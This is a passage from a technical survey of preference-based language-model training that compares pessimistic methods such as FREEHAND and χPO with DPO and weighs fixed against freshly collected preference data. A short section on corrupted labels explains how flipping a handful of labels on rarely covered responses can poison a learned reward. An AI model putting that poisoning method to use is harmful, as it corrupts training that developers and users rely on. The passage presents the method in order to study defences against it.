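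With response 3 as the baseline, responses 1 and 2 incur a large penalty for the first feature. Response 4 incurs a small one, even though no labeller has seen it. It differs from response 3 by (0, 1, 0), which is also the difference between responses 1 and 2, and the dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons of those two. An algorithm that allows for two standard errors of uncertainty would typically choose response 3, losing 0.1, until it had about 1,600 comparisons, and response 4 after that.

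Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall here shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For linear rewards with bounded coverage of the optimal policy, they also prove a lower bound that matches their general guarantee up to a constant.

### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to any class of reward functions with an algorithm called FREEHAND, which uses the worst-case rule described in the previous section. It keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of that of the maximum-likelihood fit, $\hat r$:

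$$\mathcal R(D)=\Big\{r:\ \sum_{i=1}^n\log P_r(o_i)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^n\log P_{\hat r}(o_i)-\zeta\Big\}.$$

$P_r(o_i)$ is the probability of the $i$th label if $r$ is the true reward. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the best worst-case lead over a baseline policy $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R(D)}\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big).$$

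The misleading answer D from the coverage section got the highest score allowed after beating B by chance in its only comparison. With a slack of 3, the set also contains reward functions that put D nearly 3 below B, because D would still beat B about 5% of the time under those functions. D's worst-case reward is therefore about 2 below A's. If the dataset compares B with A 468 times and the estimated gap is 1, B's worst-case lead over A is still about 0.74. FREEHAND therefore prefers B to D.

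FREEHAND needs the data to cover only the comparator policy, $\pi_c$. If the true reward is in the set, the learned policy's true lead over the baseline is at least its worst-case lead, which is at least the comparator's worst-case lead. So the learned policy falls short of the comparator by at most the difference between the comparator's true and worst-case leads. Reward errors on responses that the learned policy favours no longer enter the bound.

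With high probability,

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly $d$ for linear rewards with $d$ features. $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the link function. The coefficient $C_r$ bounds the ratio of the error in the comparator's lead over the baseline to the typical error in the dataset's reward gaps. If the baseline is one of the policies that generated the data, $C_r$ is at most the square root of the trajectory coverage coefficient.

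The last step is hard to compute. To evaluate a single policy, the algorithm has to search the whole set for the reward function under which that policy does worst, and that function changes from policy to policy. With neural networks, neither this search nor the search for the best policy has a convenient structure. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the constraint on likelihood with a penalty.

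### Does the KL penalty already provide pessimism?

The KL penalty already discourages policies from moving into poorly covered regions, and Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis gives a theoretical reason for this kind of regularisation. Huang and colleagues accept that the penalty pushes policies in the right direction but prove that it is too weak.

The first row of the table is the debugging example, where the average squared error on the reference policy's responses could be 0.01 even with an error of 1 on C. The other rows repeat the calculation for reference policies that produce C less often. A bound on rewards would cap these errors.

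| Reference probability of C | KL of "always C" | Coverage coefficient | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

From the first row to the second, the possible error grows tenfold but the KL penalty only doubles. A penalty proportional to the coverage coefficient would grow a hundredfold. This coefficient is, up to a constant, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

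Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean squared error of the reward model on the data. The error in a policy's average reward is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is its average coverage coefficient. If the policy also pays $\beta C$, the most it can gain from reward errors is

$$\max_{C}\big(\varepsilon\sqrt C-\beta C\big)=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however far it moves from the reference. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this is 0.05. The KL divergence is at most $\log C$, and $\varepsilon\sqrt C-\beta\log C$ grows without limit.

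Huang and colleagues construct an example where this matters. Half the time, the reference policy produces a safe response with a reward of 1/2. It produces each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Its other responses all have a reward of 0. The developer knows all this except which rare response has the reward of 1.

With 1,000 pairs, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears. The data then fit both possible reward functions equally well, and the developer may pick the wrong one. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal KL-regularised policy for the wrong reward function writes the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.02. A policy that always writes the safe response would get 0.5, and its coverage coefficient is only 2. With a combined χ² and KL penalty and the same $\beta$, the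 policy writes the safe response more than 99% of the time.

A larger $\beta$ would help DPO here. At $\beta=0.15$, its policy produces the safe response 94% of the time. But suppose half of the prompts are of a second kind, where the reference policy produces the best response half the time and that response's reward is only 0.07 higher than the others'. With any $\beta$ above 0.07, DPO's policy then produces this response at most 73% of the time. In a construction of this kind, Huang and colleagues prove that for every $\beta$, DPO's shortfall is of order $1/\log n$ or more with at least some fixed probability. The shortfall of their own method is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

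### χPO

Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), builds the stronger penalty into the DPO loss. Let $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The combined penalty averages the function $\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ over the reference policy's responses, where the first part gives the χ² divergence and the second gives the KL divergence. At the optimum, the derivative of the penalised reward with respect to each response's probability must be the same for all responses to a prompt. Differentiating gives

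$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\text{a constant for the prompt},\qquad \varphi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The constant cancels when we compare two responses, as it does in DPO. The only change to the loss, apart from limiting the implied reward gap to a fixed range, is therefore to replace $\log z$ with $z+\log z$:

$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\beta\varphi(z_{w,i})-\beta\varphi(z_{l,i})\big).$$

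The KL term is still necessary because, with the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for their rewards then fails.

Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and the loss requires an implied reward gap of 1 between a preferred response and one whose probability hasn't changed. DPO has to multiply the preferred response's probability by $e^{20}$, or about 490 million, while χPO has to multiply it by about 18.

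If $\beta$ suits the comparator policy $\pi_c$, then with high probability

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ B\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^{\pi_c}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, $B$ limits the implied reward gaps, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The only coverage coefficient in the bound is the comparator's. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data χPO shouldn't do much worse than the model it started from.

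The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty and that $\beta$ is well chosen. The best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which a developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues give a default $\beta$ that doesn't depend on this coverage, but the bound then grows with $\mathcal C^{\pi_c}$ instead of its square root.

They compared χPO with DPO in the summarisation experiment described above. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

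| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (± 1.3) | 55.8% (± 2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (± 0.6) | 50.3% (± 0.8) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (± 1.6) | 38.0% (± 0.7) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (± 1.6) | 14.7% (± 3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (± 2.3) | 3.4% (± 1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (± 0.8) | 0.5% (± 0.2) |

In the standard setting, with one pass and $\beta=0.05$, DPO and χPO are about equally good. χPO tolerates long training and weak regularisation better than DPO, so a developer who chooses these settings badly loses much less with it, though its win rate also falls after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. The same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so each row compares the methods at different strengths of regularisation. The experiment covers only one small model and one task.

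### The dispute over adding an SFT loss

A simpler proposal is to add an imitation term to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this from a pessimistic objective similar to FREEHAND's. It replaces the set of plausible reward functions with a penalty for fitting the labels badly:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+L(r)\Big\}.$$

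$L(r)$ is the usual reward-model loss, $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and "base" is a baseline policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy solving this problem falls short of any comparator that the data cover by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$.

They make the problem practical by swapping the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the familiar KL-regularised optimum, and its penalised reward is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves $-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. Dropping the part that doesn't depend on $\pi$ gives

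$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{base}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments these are the preferred responses, so the policy learns to imitate them as well as to rank the pairs. They call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and report that it beats DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 in the training setups of two Zephyr chat models.

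To justify the swap, they assume a condition that holds when the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed architecture generally don't. Huang and colleagues argue that the condition is unrealistic for language models and prove that the guarantee can fail without it.

In their example with two rare responses, the algorithm in its original order chooses a policy that does well under both possible reward functions, which is to write the safe response. After the swap, it first picks one of the two reward functions and then finds the best policy for it, so it may write the worthless rare response. The SFT loss can't prevent this because neither rare response appears in the data, and the loss treats them identically. If the class of reward functions also contained the average of the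 two, both rare responses would have a reward of 1/2 under that average. The best policy would then almost always write the safe response, because the reference policy writes it far more often.

Huang and colleagues prove that this failure occurs with at least some fixed probability for any weight on the SFT loss. They don't dispute the guarantee of pessimism for the original objective, but its proof doesn't carry over to the loss that developers train on. Their counterexample uses a class of just two reward functions, so it doesn't show that the SFT loss is useless in practice. The SFT loss does directly oppose a fall in the probability of preferred responses.

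### When greedy solutions are enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove guarantees for an algorithm without pessimism, which seems to contradict all this. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the optimal KL-regularised policy for that estimate. With single-policy coverage, they show that the number of samples needed for a shortfall of $\epsilon$ grows only as $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ in the pessimistic guarantees above.

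The difference is in how they measure success. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues compare policies by their true reward, $V$. Wu and colleagues use the regularised objective $J$, with $\beta$ fixed in advance. As the background section showed, a policy's shortfall in $J$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, this shortfall is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, so halving $\varepsilon$ divides the bound by four.

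In the debugging example with $\beta=1$, overestimating C's reward by 0.5 costs about 0.015 in $J$, and overestimating it by 0.25 costs about 0.003.

Regularisation also makes coverage easier. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate for the optimal policy has probabilities within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's. The probabilities of any two candidates therefore differ by at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, so data that cover one candidate also cover the rest to some extent. These candidates don't include the greedy policy that would be optimal without regularisation, which always chooses a single response.

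These factors are modest when $\beta$ is 1 but enormous when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.05$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 490 million. A developer who wants a policy with high true reward has to lower $\beta$ as the dataset grows, because a large $\beta$ keeps the target close to the reference policy. Greedy training is therefore a good way to reach the regularised target, but it doesn't ensure that the target has high true reward.

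### Preferences that no reward can explain

People may prefer one response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. No reward function can represent such a cycle. When preferences are circular, theorists look for a minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Finding one is like solving a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy.

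Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for this goal. They construct two problems in which a minimax winner has a coverage coefficient of at most 2, yet every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, no matter how many labels it has.

For example, suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of short and long answers but no illustrated ones, and labellers choose between short and long answers at random. In one world, labellers prefer short answers to illustrated ones two-thirds of the time and always prefer illustrated answers to long ones. In the other world, the preferences for short and long answers are swapped. Short answers are the minimax winner in the first world and long answers in the second, and the dataset covers both kinds of answer well. But the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so an algorithm can't use them to work out which world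 it is in. Whatever policy it chooses, some opponent beats that policy at least 58% of the time in one of the worlds.

This couldn't happen under the Bradley–Terry model. If short and long answers each won half of their comparisons with each other, their rewards would be equal, and both would do equally well against illustrated answers. Without a reward, an algorithm has to estimate how a policy does against each possible opponent, and data on the policy's own responses are not enough for that.

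Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO for this setting. It fits a preference model once, then repeatedly improves the policy against the policy's own current version. The guarantee requires that, for any policy, the data cover a near-best response to that policy.

In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) study a version of the game with a KL penalty on both players. Their algorithm fits the preferences by least squares and solves the resulting game without pessimism. The shortfall, measured in the regularised game, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for an earlier pessimistic method. The data must cover every pair of policies in which one player plays the equilibrium and the other plays anything, a condition called unilateral coverage.

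Wu and colleagues also treat general preferences, and claim the same rate with single-policy coverage. The limited ratios between candidate policies probably explain much of this difference. If the reference policy never writes illustrated answers, a KL penalty prevents any opponent from writing them, so the example above no longer causes a problem. But the penalty changes the game, and the resulting policy may still lose to illustrated answers when an opponent does write them.

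| Method | Target | Coverage required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | True reward | One comparator policy | Order 1/√n |
| Wu and colleagues | Regularised reward or game, fixed β | One policy | Order 1/n |
| Iterative χPO | Game without a penalty | A near-best response to any policy | Order 1/√n |
| Zhang and colleagues | Regularised game, fixed β | Equilibrium against any deviation | Order 1/n |

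The rate for iterative χPO also assumes enough unlabelled responses, and the constants in the table's bounds differ greatly.

### Corrupted labels

Pessimism protects against chance errors in the labels, but its guarantees assume that the labels follow the preference model. Suppose one label in ten is flipped at random. In the debugging example, C would then beat B about 80% of the time instead of 88%, and the estimated gap between them would fall from 2 to about 1.4. Collecting more labels would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. FREEHAND's set of plausible reward functions would eventually exclude the true one, so the argument for its guarantee would no longer apply.

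If the developer knows that a fraction $q$ of labels are flipped at random, replacing $\sigma(z)$ in the likelihood with $(1-q)\sigma(z)+q\,\sigma(-z)$ removes this bias. It also limits how much any single label can affect the loss. Deliberate corruption is harder to handle.

When a dataset covers a response poorly, an attacker can corrupt its learned reward by flipping only a few labels. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs from the SFT model, C appears in about 20 informative comparisons and should win about 18 of them. Flipping six of those wins, or 0.6% of the dataset's labels, is enough to make C's best-fitting reward lower than B's. Reversing the order of A and B, which appear together in 468 comparisons, would require flipping more than 100 labels.

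DPO-COV is a variant of DPO named after the three problems it addresses together: corruption, overoptimisation and verbosity. The combination makes sense because a pessimistic algorithm that treats every label as correct will count a corrupted comparison as real evidence about a rare response.

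## Fixed data against fresh data: what the comparison shows

The remedies in the previous section make better use of labels a developer already has. A developer can also keep collecting data as the policy changes, either by scoring fresh responses with the old reward model or by having people label them. Only new human labels add information about what people prefer.

In the debugging example, the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ writes C 11% of the time. Among 1,000 new pairs sampled from this policy, about 193 compare C with another answer, up from 20 in the original dataset. If people label these pairs, the estimate of C's reward becomes much more accurate. If the old reward model labels them, the labels add no information about C's reward beyond what the original dataset provided. Yet training on fresh responses labeled by the old reward model often works better than training directly on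 the fixed pairs, and researchers disagree about why.

### Fresh responses, old labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an influential controlled comparison of offline and online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and used it to relabel the same pairs, so that its preferences became the ground truth. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, varying only the source of the pairs. The offline policies learned from the relabelled pairs, while the online policies learned from pairs they sampled themselves. A 770-million-parameter preference model, trained on the same relabelled pairs, labelled the sampled pairs during training.

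Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. On four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations, the quality of both kinds of policy rose and then fell as divergence increased. The online policies were generally better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset. Poor tuning of the offline policies is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for them and only one for the online policies.

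They then tested five explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare accuracy on pairs with quality of writing | Little correlation |
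| The loss compares two responses | Only imitate the preferred response | A gap remained on most datasets |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test separates the effect of a dataset's coverage from the effect of the order in which training uses it. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling the pairs keeps the same responses and labels but removes most of the advantage. A little shuffling does no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

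How much the order of the pairs matters depends on the loss and the model, so this result doesn't rule out coverage as an explanation in general. When the policy only imitated preferred responses, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as training online. Larger policies also gained more from the shuffled pairs on two of three tasks.

Accuracy on the dataset's preference pairs was a poor guide to response quality. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies. A developer who monitors only this accuracy could therefore choose the worse model.

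Tang and colleagues also varied the fixed dataset. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better than pairs from two later policies, even when the later policies differed greatly in quality. Widening the quality gap did not help by itself. This supports the standard practice of sampling from the SFT model, at least for these small models.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) supports the finding that slightly old responses are good enough. It compares DPO on fixed data with versions that sample new responses, on tasks with and without checkable answers. Fully online DPO did much better than offline DPO and about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. A semi-online version, which updates the sampling model only occasionally, came close to both.

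### Why the two routes can share an optimum

If all the reward model's information comes from the fixed pairs, using it to label new responses should not help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing data can't add information about its source. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs have the same optimal policies.

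The proof is simplest without a reference policy and with $\beta=1$. Any policy then implies a reward, $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. If the candidate reward models are exactly the rewards that the available policies imply, fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly are the same optimization problem. So if direct training finds $\hat\pi$, training a reward model finds $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$.

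The second stage of the reward-model route maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness. Its optimal policy is

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(x,y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x),$$

which is the policy that direct training had already found. With a reference policy, the same argument shows that the reward-model route and DPO agree, provided the available policies include the best-fitting ones among all possible policies.

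The theorem holds for any number of pairs and any coverage. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs more coverage than the reward-model route, because the data can allow many optimal policies. If no pair contains C, the labels allow any reward for C, so both routes have optimal policies that produce C too often. Song and colleagues give the reward-model route an advantage by limiting the reward model's scores, so the two routes no longer search equivalent classes.

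### Is judging easier than generating?

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, so Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two routes also agree in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both routes. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original pairs, and kept the best and worst as a new pair. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

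| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, samples from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, samples from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Sampling from the SFT model adds about six points over ordinary DPO, with the same starting model and number of training steps. All the samples came from one batch drawn before training, so the gain doesn't require continuous sampling. But the best and worst of 25 summaries may differ more than the two summaries in an original pair, which could explain part of the gain. In the last row, the DPO model also becomes the reference policy, which allows training to move further from the SFT model.

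Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations and question Tang and colleagues' view that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. They object that the labels on those samples contain no new human judgements. In other areas of reinforcement learning, interaction also lets an agent learn to recover from its mistakes, but a language model usually can't delete a token it has written. This second objection is weaker for models that correct themselves later in the same response.

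DPO may also trail online methods because it fails to stay near the reference policy. Adding a KL penalty on fresh responses, as Hybrid Preference Optimization does, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Swamy and colleagues also found a gap when the offline and online methods used the same form of regularisation.

A third possibility is that extra samples make optimisation easier, even when they contain no new information. If so, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

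Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset of pairs from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. DPO reached 56.8%, and a further round on samples from the DPO model raised this to 65.2%, so the advantage of fresh data didn't depend on varied data. But online training on samples from the SFT model reached 58.8%, only two points above DPO, compared with six points in the original experiment. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from using other models' responses, although the labeller also changed.

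They do find that reward models generalise better. The table shows the average likelihood that each kind of model assigned to held-out preference labels.

| Model of preferences | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Policy, no reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Policy with a reference (DPO) | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The separate reward model was also best at choosing among up to 25 new summaries. Swamy and colleagues don't reject better generalisation as an explanation, but point out that it doesn't account for why two networks with the same starting weights and data would generalise differently.

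Their preferred explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than generating. For example, checking whether a diagnosis explains a crash can be much simpler than finding the diagnosis. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn a simple judging rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for such simple rewards, while DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same pairs.

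Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would give the same result as the two-stage method if it were restricted to the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no practical way to do this without training a reward model first. Their explanation resembles Shi and colleagues' argument that a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

The paper argues that summaries are easier to judge than to write, and as evidence it shows that reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters choose among summaries about equally well. This result fits the explanation, but the dataset may also be too small for a larger reward model to be useful.

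Two further experiments were designed to remove the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden reference summary. The reward model therefore had to predict the hidden summary, which is about as hard as writing it. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

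Both results match the prediction, but neither isolates the cause. A fixed dataset can also cover short responses much more easily, so coverage could explain the small gain on two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L experiment, a reward model that can't predict the hidden summaries would give poor labels, whatever causes the usual gap between fixed and fresh data.

The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear with unlimited human preferences. Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and found that the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that the available dataset is still far too small to determine the policy fully. Their explanation is plausible and has survived several tests, but it is not yet established.

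### What fresh labels add

Fresh labels can give an advantage even when judging and generating are equally hard, because each batch can come from a better policy than the last. Kim and colleagues prove this for policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ contains the weights to learn. They call these linear softmax policies and assume that one of them is the target. They also assume an exact labeller, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward.

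Let $R$ limit the distance between the initial weights and the target weights. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient for the target among policies within distance $r$ of it. For any algorithm that learns only from $n$ pairs sampled from the initial policy, the worst-case error in the weights is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(R)}{n}},$$

ignoring factors that depend on the number of features. As in the earlier lower bounds, the hard case involves a response that the target writes often and the initial policy rarely does, so informative pairs stay equally rare however many the developer collects.

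Now suppose that the developer trains on one labelled batch, samples the next batch from the updated policy and repeats. If the policy's weights are within $r_k$ of the target before a round, then afterwards the squared error is at most about

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $n$ is now the size of one batch and $a$ collects the other factors. The smaller error puts the new policy closer to the target, so it writes the target's responses more often. The next batch therefore has better coverage, which reduces the error again. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. It requires no special exploration.

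For example, take the general upper bound $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and batches large enough that $a/n=0.005$.

| Batch | Coverage coefficient | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

If all four batches came from the initial policy, the error would be 0.71. Under the same formula, reaching an error of 0.078 with fixed data would take about 334 batches. Most of the improvement comes early, and after that batch size limits the error rather than coverage.

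The first batch still has to contain enough information to improve the policy. In this example, if each batch were less than about 22% of its current size, the first bound would exceed the starting distance of 3 and the argument couldn't begin. With fresh labels, it therefore still takes work to find a good response that the initial policy almost never writes, but that work doesn't have to be repeated for every gain in accuracy.

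Fixed data needs at least on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, successive batches need about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C(R)$ pairs in total, whichever is larger. Kim and colleagues also find that the middle batches can be smaller under a slightly stronger assumption. Large batches matter most at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the goal is precision.

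The assumption of an exact labeller is important because training converges to whatever the labeller prefers, including any mistakes that an AI judge rewards.

### Designing the pairs in advance

A developer can also improve coverage by choosing which responses to compare. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make the labels informative. This distribution is based on a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty in predicted reward across all responses.

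In the debugging example, where knowing the reward of one answer doesn't help estimate another's, such a design would sample A, B and C equally often. The first round then gives a rough estimate of every reward, including those of responses the SFT model rarely generates. This is enough to produce a policy with good coverage, and the second round makes the estimate precise for the responses the target policy is likely to generate.

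The guarantee requires two rounds and a number of pairs proportional to $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. This number no longer depends on the coverage of the initial policy. An earlier iterative method by Xiong and colleagues also avoids this dependence, but it needs a number of rounds that grows with $d$ and has to recompute its exploration policy after each one.

The designed half of the data doesn't depend on the policy, so a developer could prepare it before training. The same reasoning suggests that a fixed dataset could be much better than one sampled only from the SFT model. Kim and colleagues report no experiments with this method. The method requires known features, a separate calculation for every prompt and a way to obtain the responses the design selects. For a language model, some of those responses might be text that no existing model would write.

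### Experiments with new labels

Kim and colleagues tested successive batches without the design. Fixed reward models supplied the labels, so their scores in effect defined the true preferences. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia model improved over five rounds of new pairs, while DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. However, the online model was trained on five times as many labelled pairs. Training on a fixed dataset of the same total size would show how much of the gain came from sampling the updated policy.

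They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its scores on TruthfulQA (a test of resistance to common misconceptions) and ARC Challenge (a set of science questions).

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO on fixed pairs, three passes | 41.3% | 57.2 | 65.6 |
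| New pairs, after round 1 | 39.8% | 53.6 | 63.5 |
| New pairs, after round 2 | 43.2% | 54.9 | 64.2 |
| New pairs, after round 3 | 45.4% | 55.5 | 64.5 |

Training on fresh pairs gave chat scores about four points higher than training on fixed pairs, but the fixed pairs gave better scores on the other two tests. The advantage of fresh data can therefore depend on what the developer measures.

When a reward model supplies the labels, converting its scores into single preferences discards information. Kim and colleagues show that training directly on score differences can make the error shrink as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, until the reward model's errors limit further improvement. One such method, REBEL, uses the latest policy as its reference in each round. Its AlpacaEval win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, as expected if repeated updates weaken the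 overall KL penalty. A version that corrects for this weakening kept improving and reached 44.1%.

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). With Gemma language models, its online algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The algorithm updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, and uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons. These changes work together, so the tenfold saving isn't due to fresh labels alone. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving with a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

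A fair comparison also needs the same labeller for both datasets. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses PairRM, an automatic preference model, to relabel the existing responses in UltraFeedback, so that a difference between datasets doesn't simply reflect a change of labeller.

### The case for a fixed dataset

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticises fixed datasets for using expensive human feedback inefficiently, but notes that most RLHF implementations rely on them. One reason is that people can label a fixed dataset once, at their own pace, and developers can reuse it for many models. Collecting labels during training means waiting for people between rounds or paying for an automatic judge.

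Fixed data also makes experiments easier to reproduce. Two developers can train different algorithms on the same pairs and attribute any difference in results to the algorithms. With fresh data, each algorithm creates its own dataset, so a small change early in training can alter all the later examples.

A fixed dataset also prevents a feedback loop between the policy and a flawed judge. Its labels may be wrong, but the policy can't generate new responses that exploit the judge's mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, but training still relied on the model's labels. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that repeated training on one AI judge's feedback can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

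*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online methods often produce better results but still argues for work on offline methods, particularly those that go beyond DPO. Some methods now combine fixed and fresh data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) learns from fixed pairs of responses that are hard to separate, and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to set the size of each training step. This provides some information about the current policy without requiring more preference labels.

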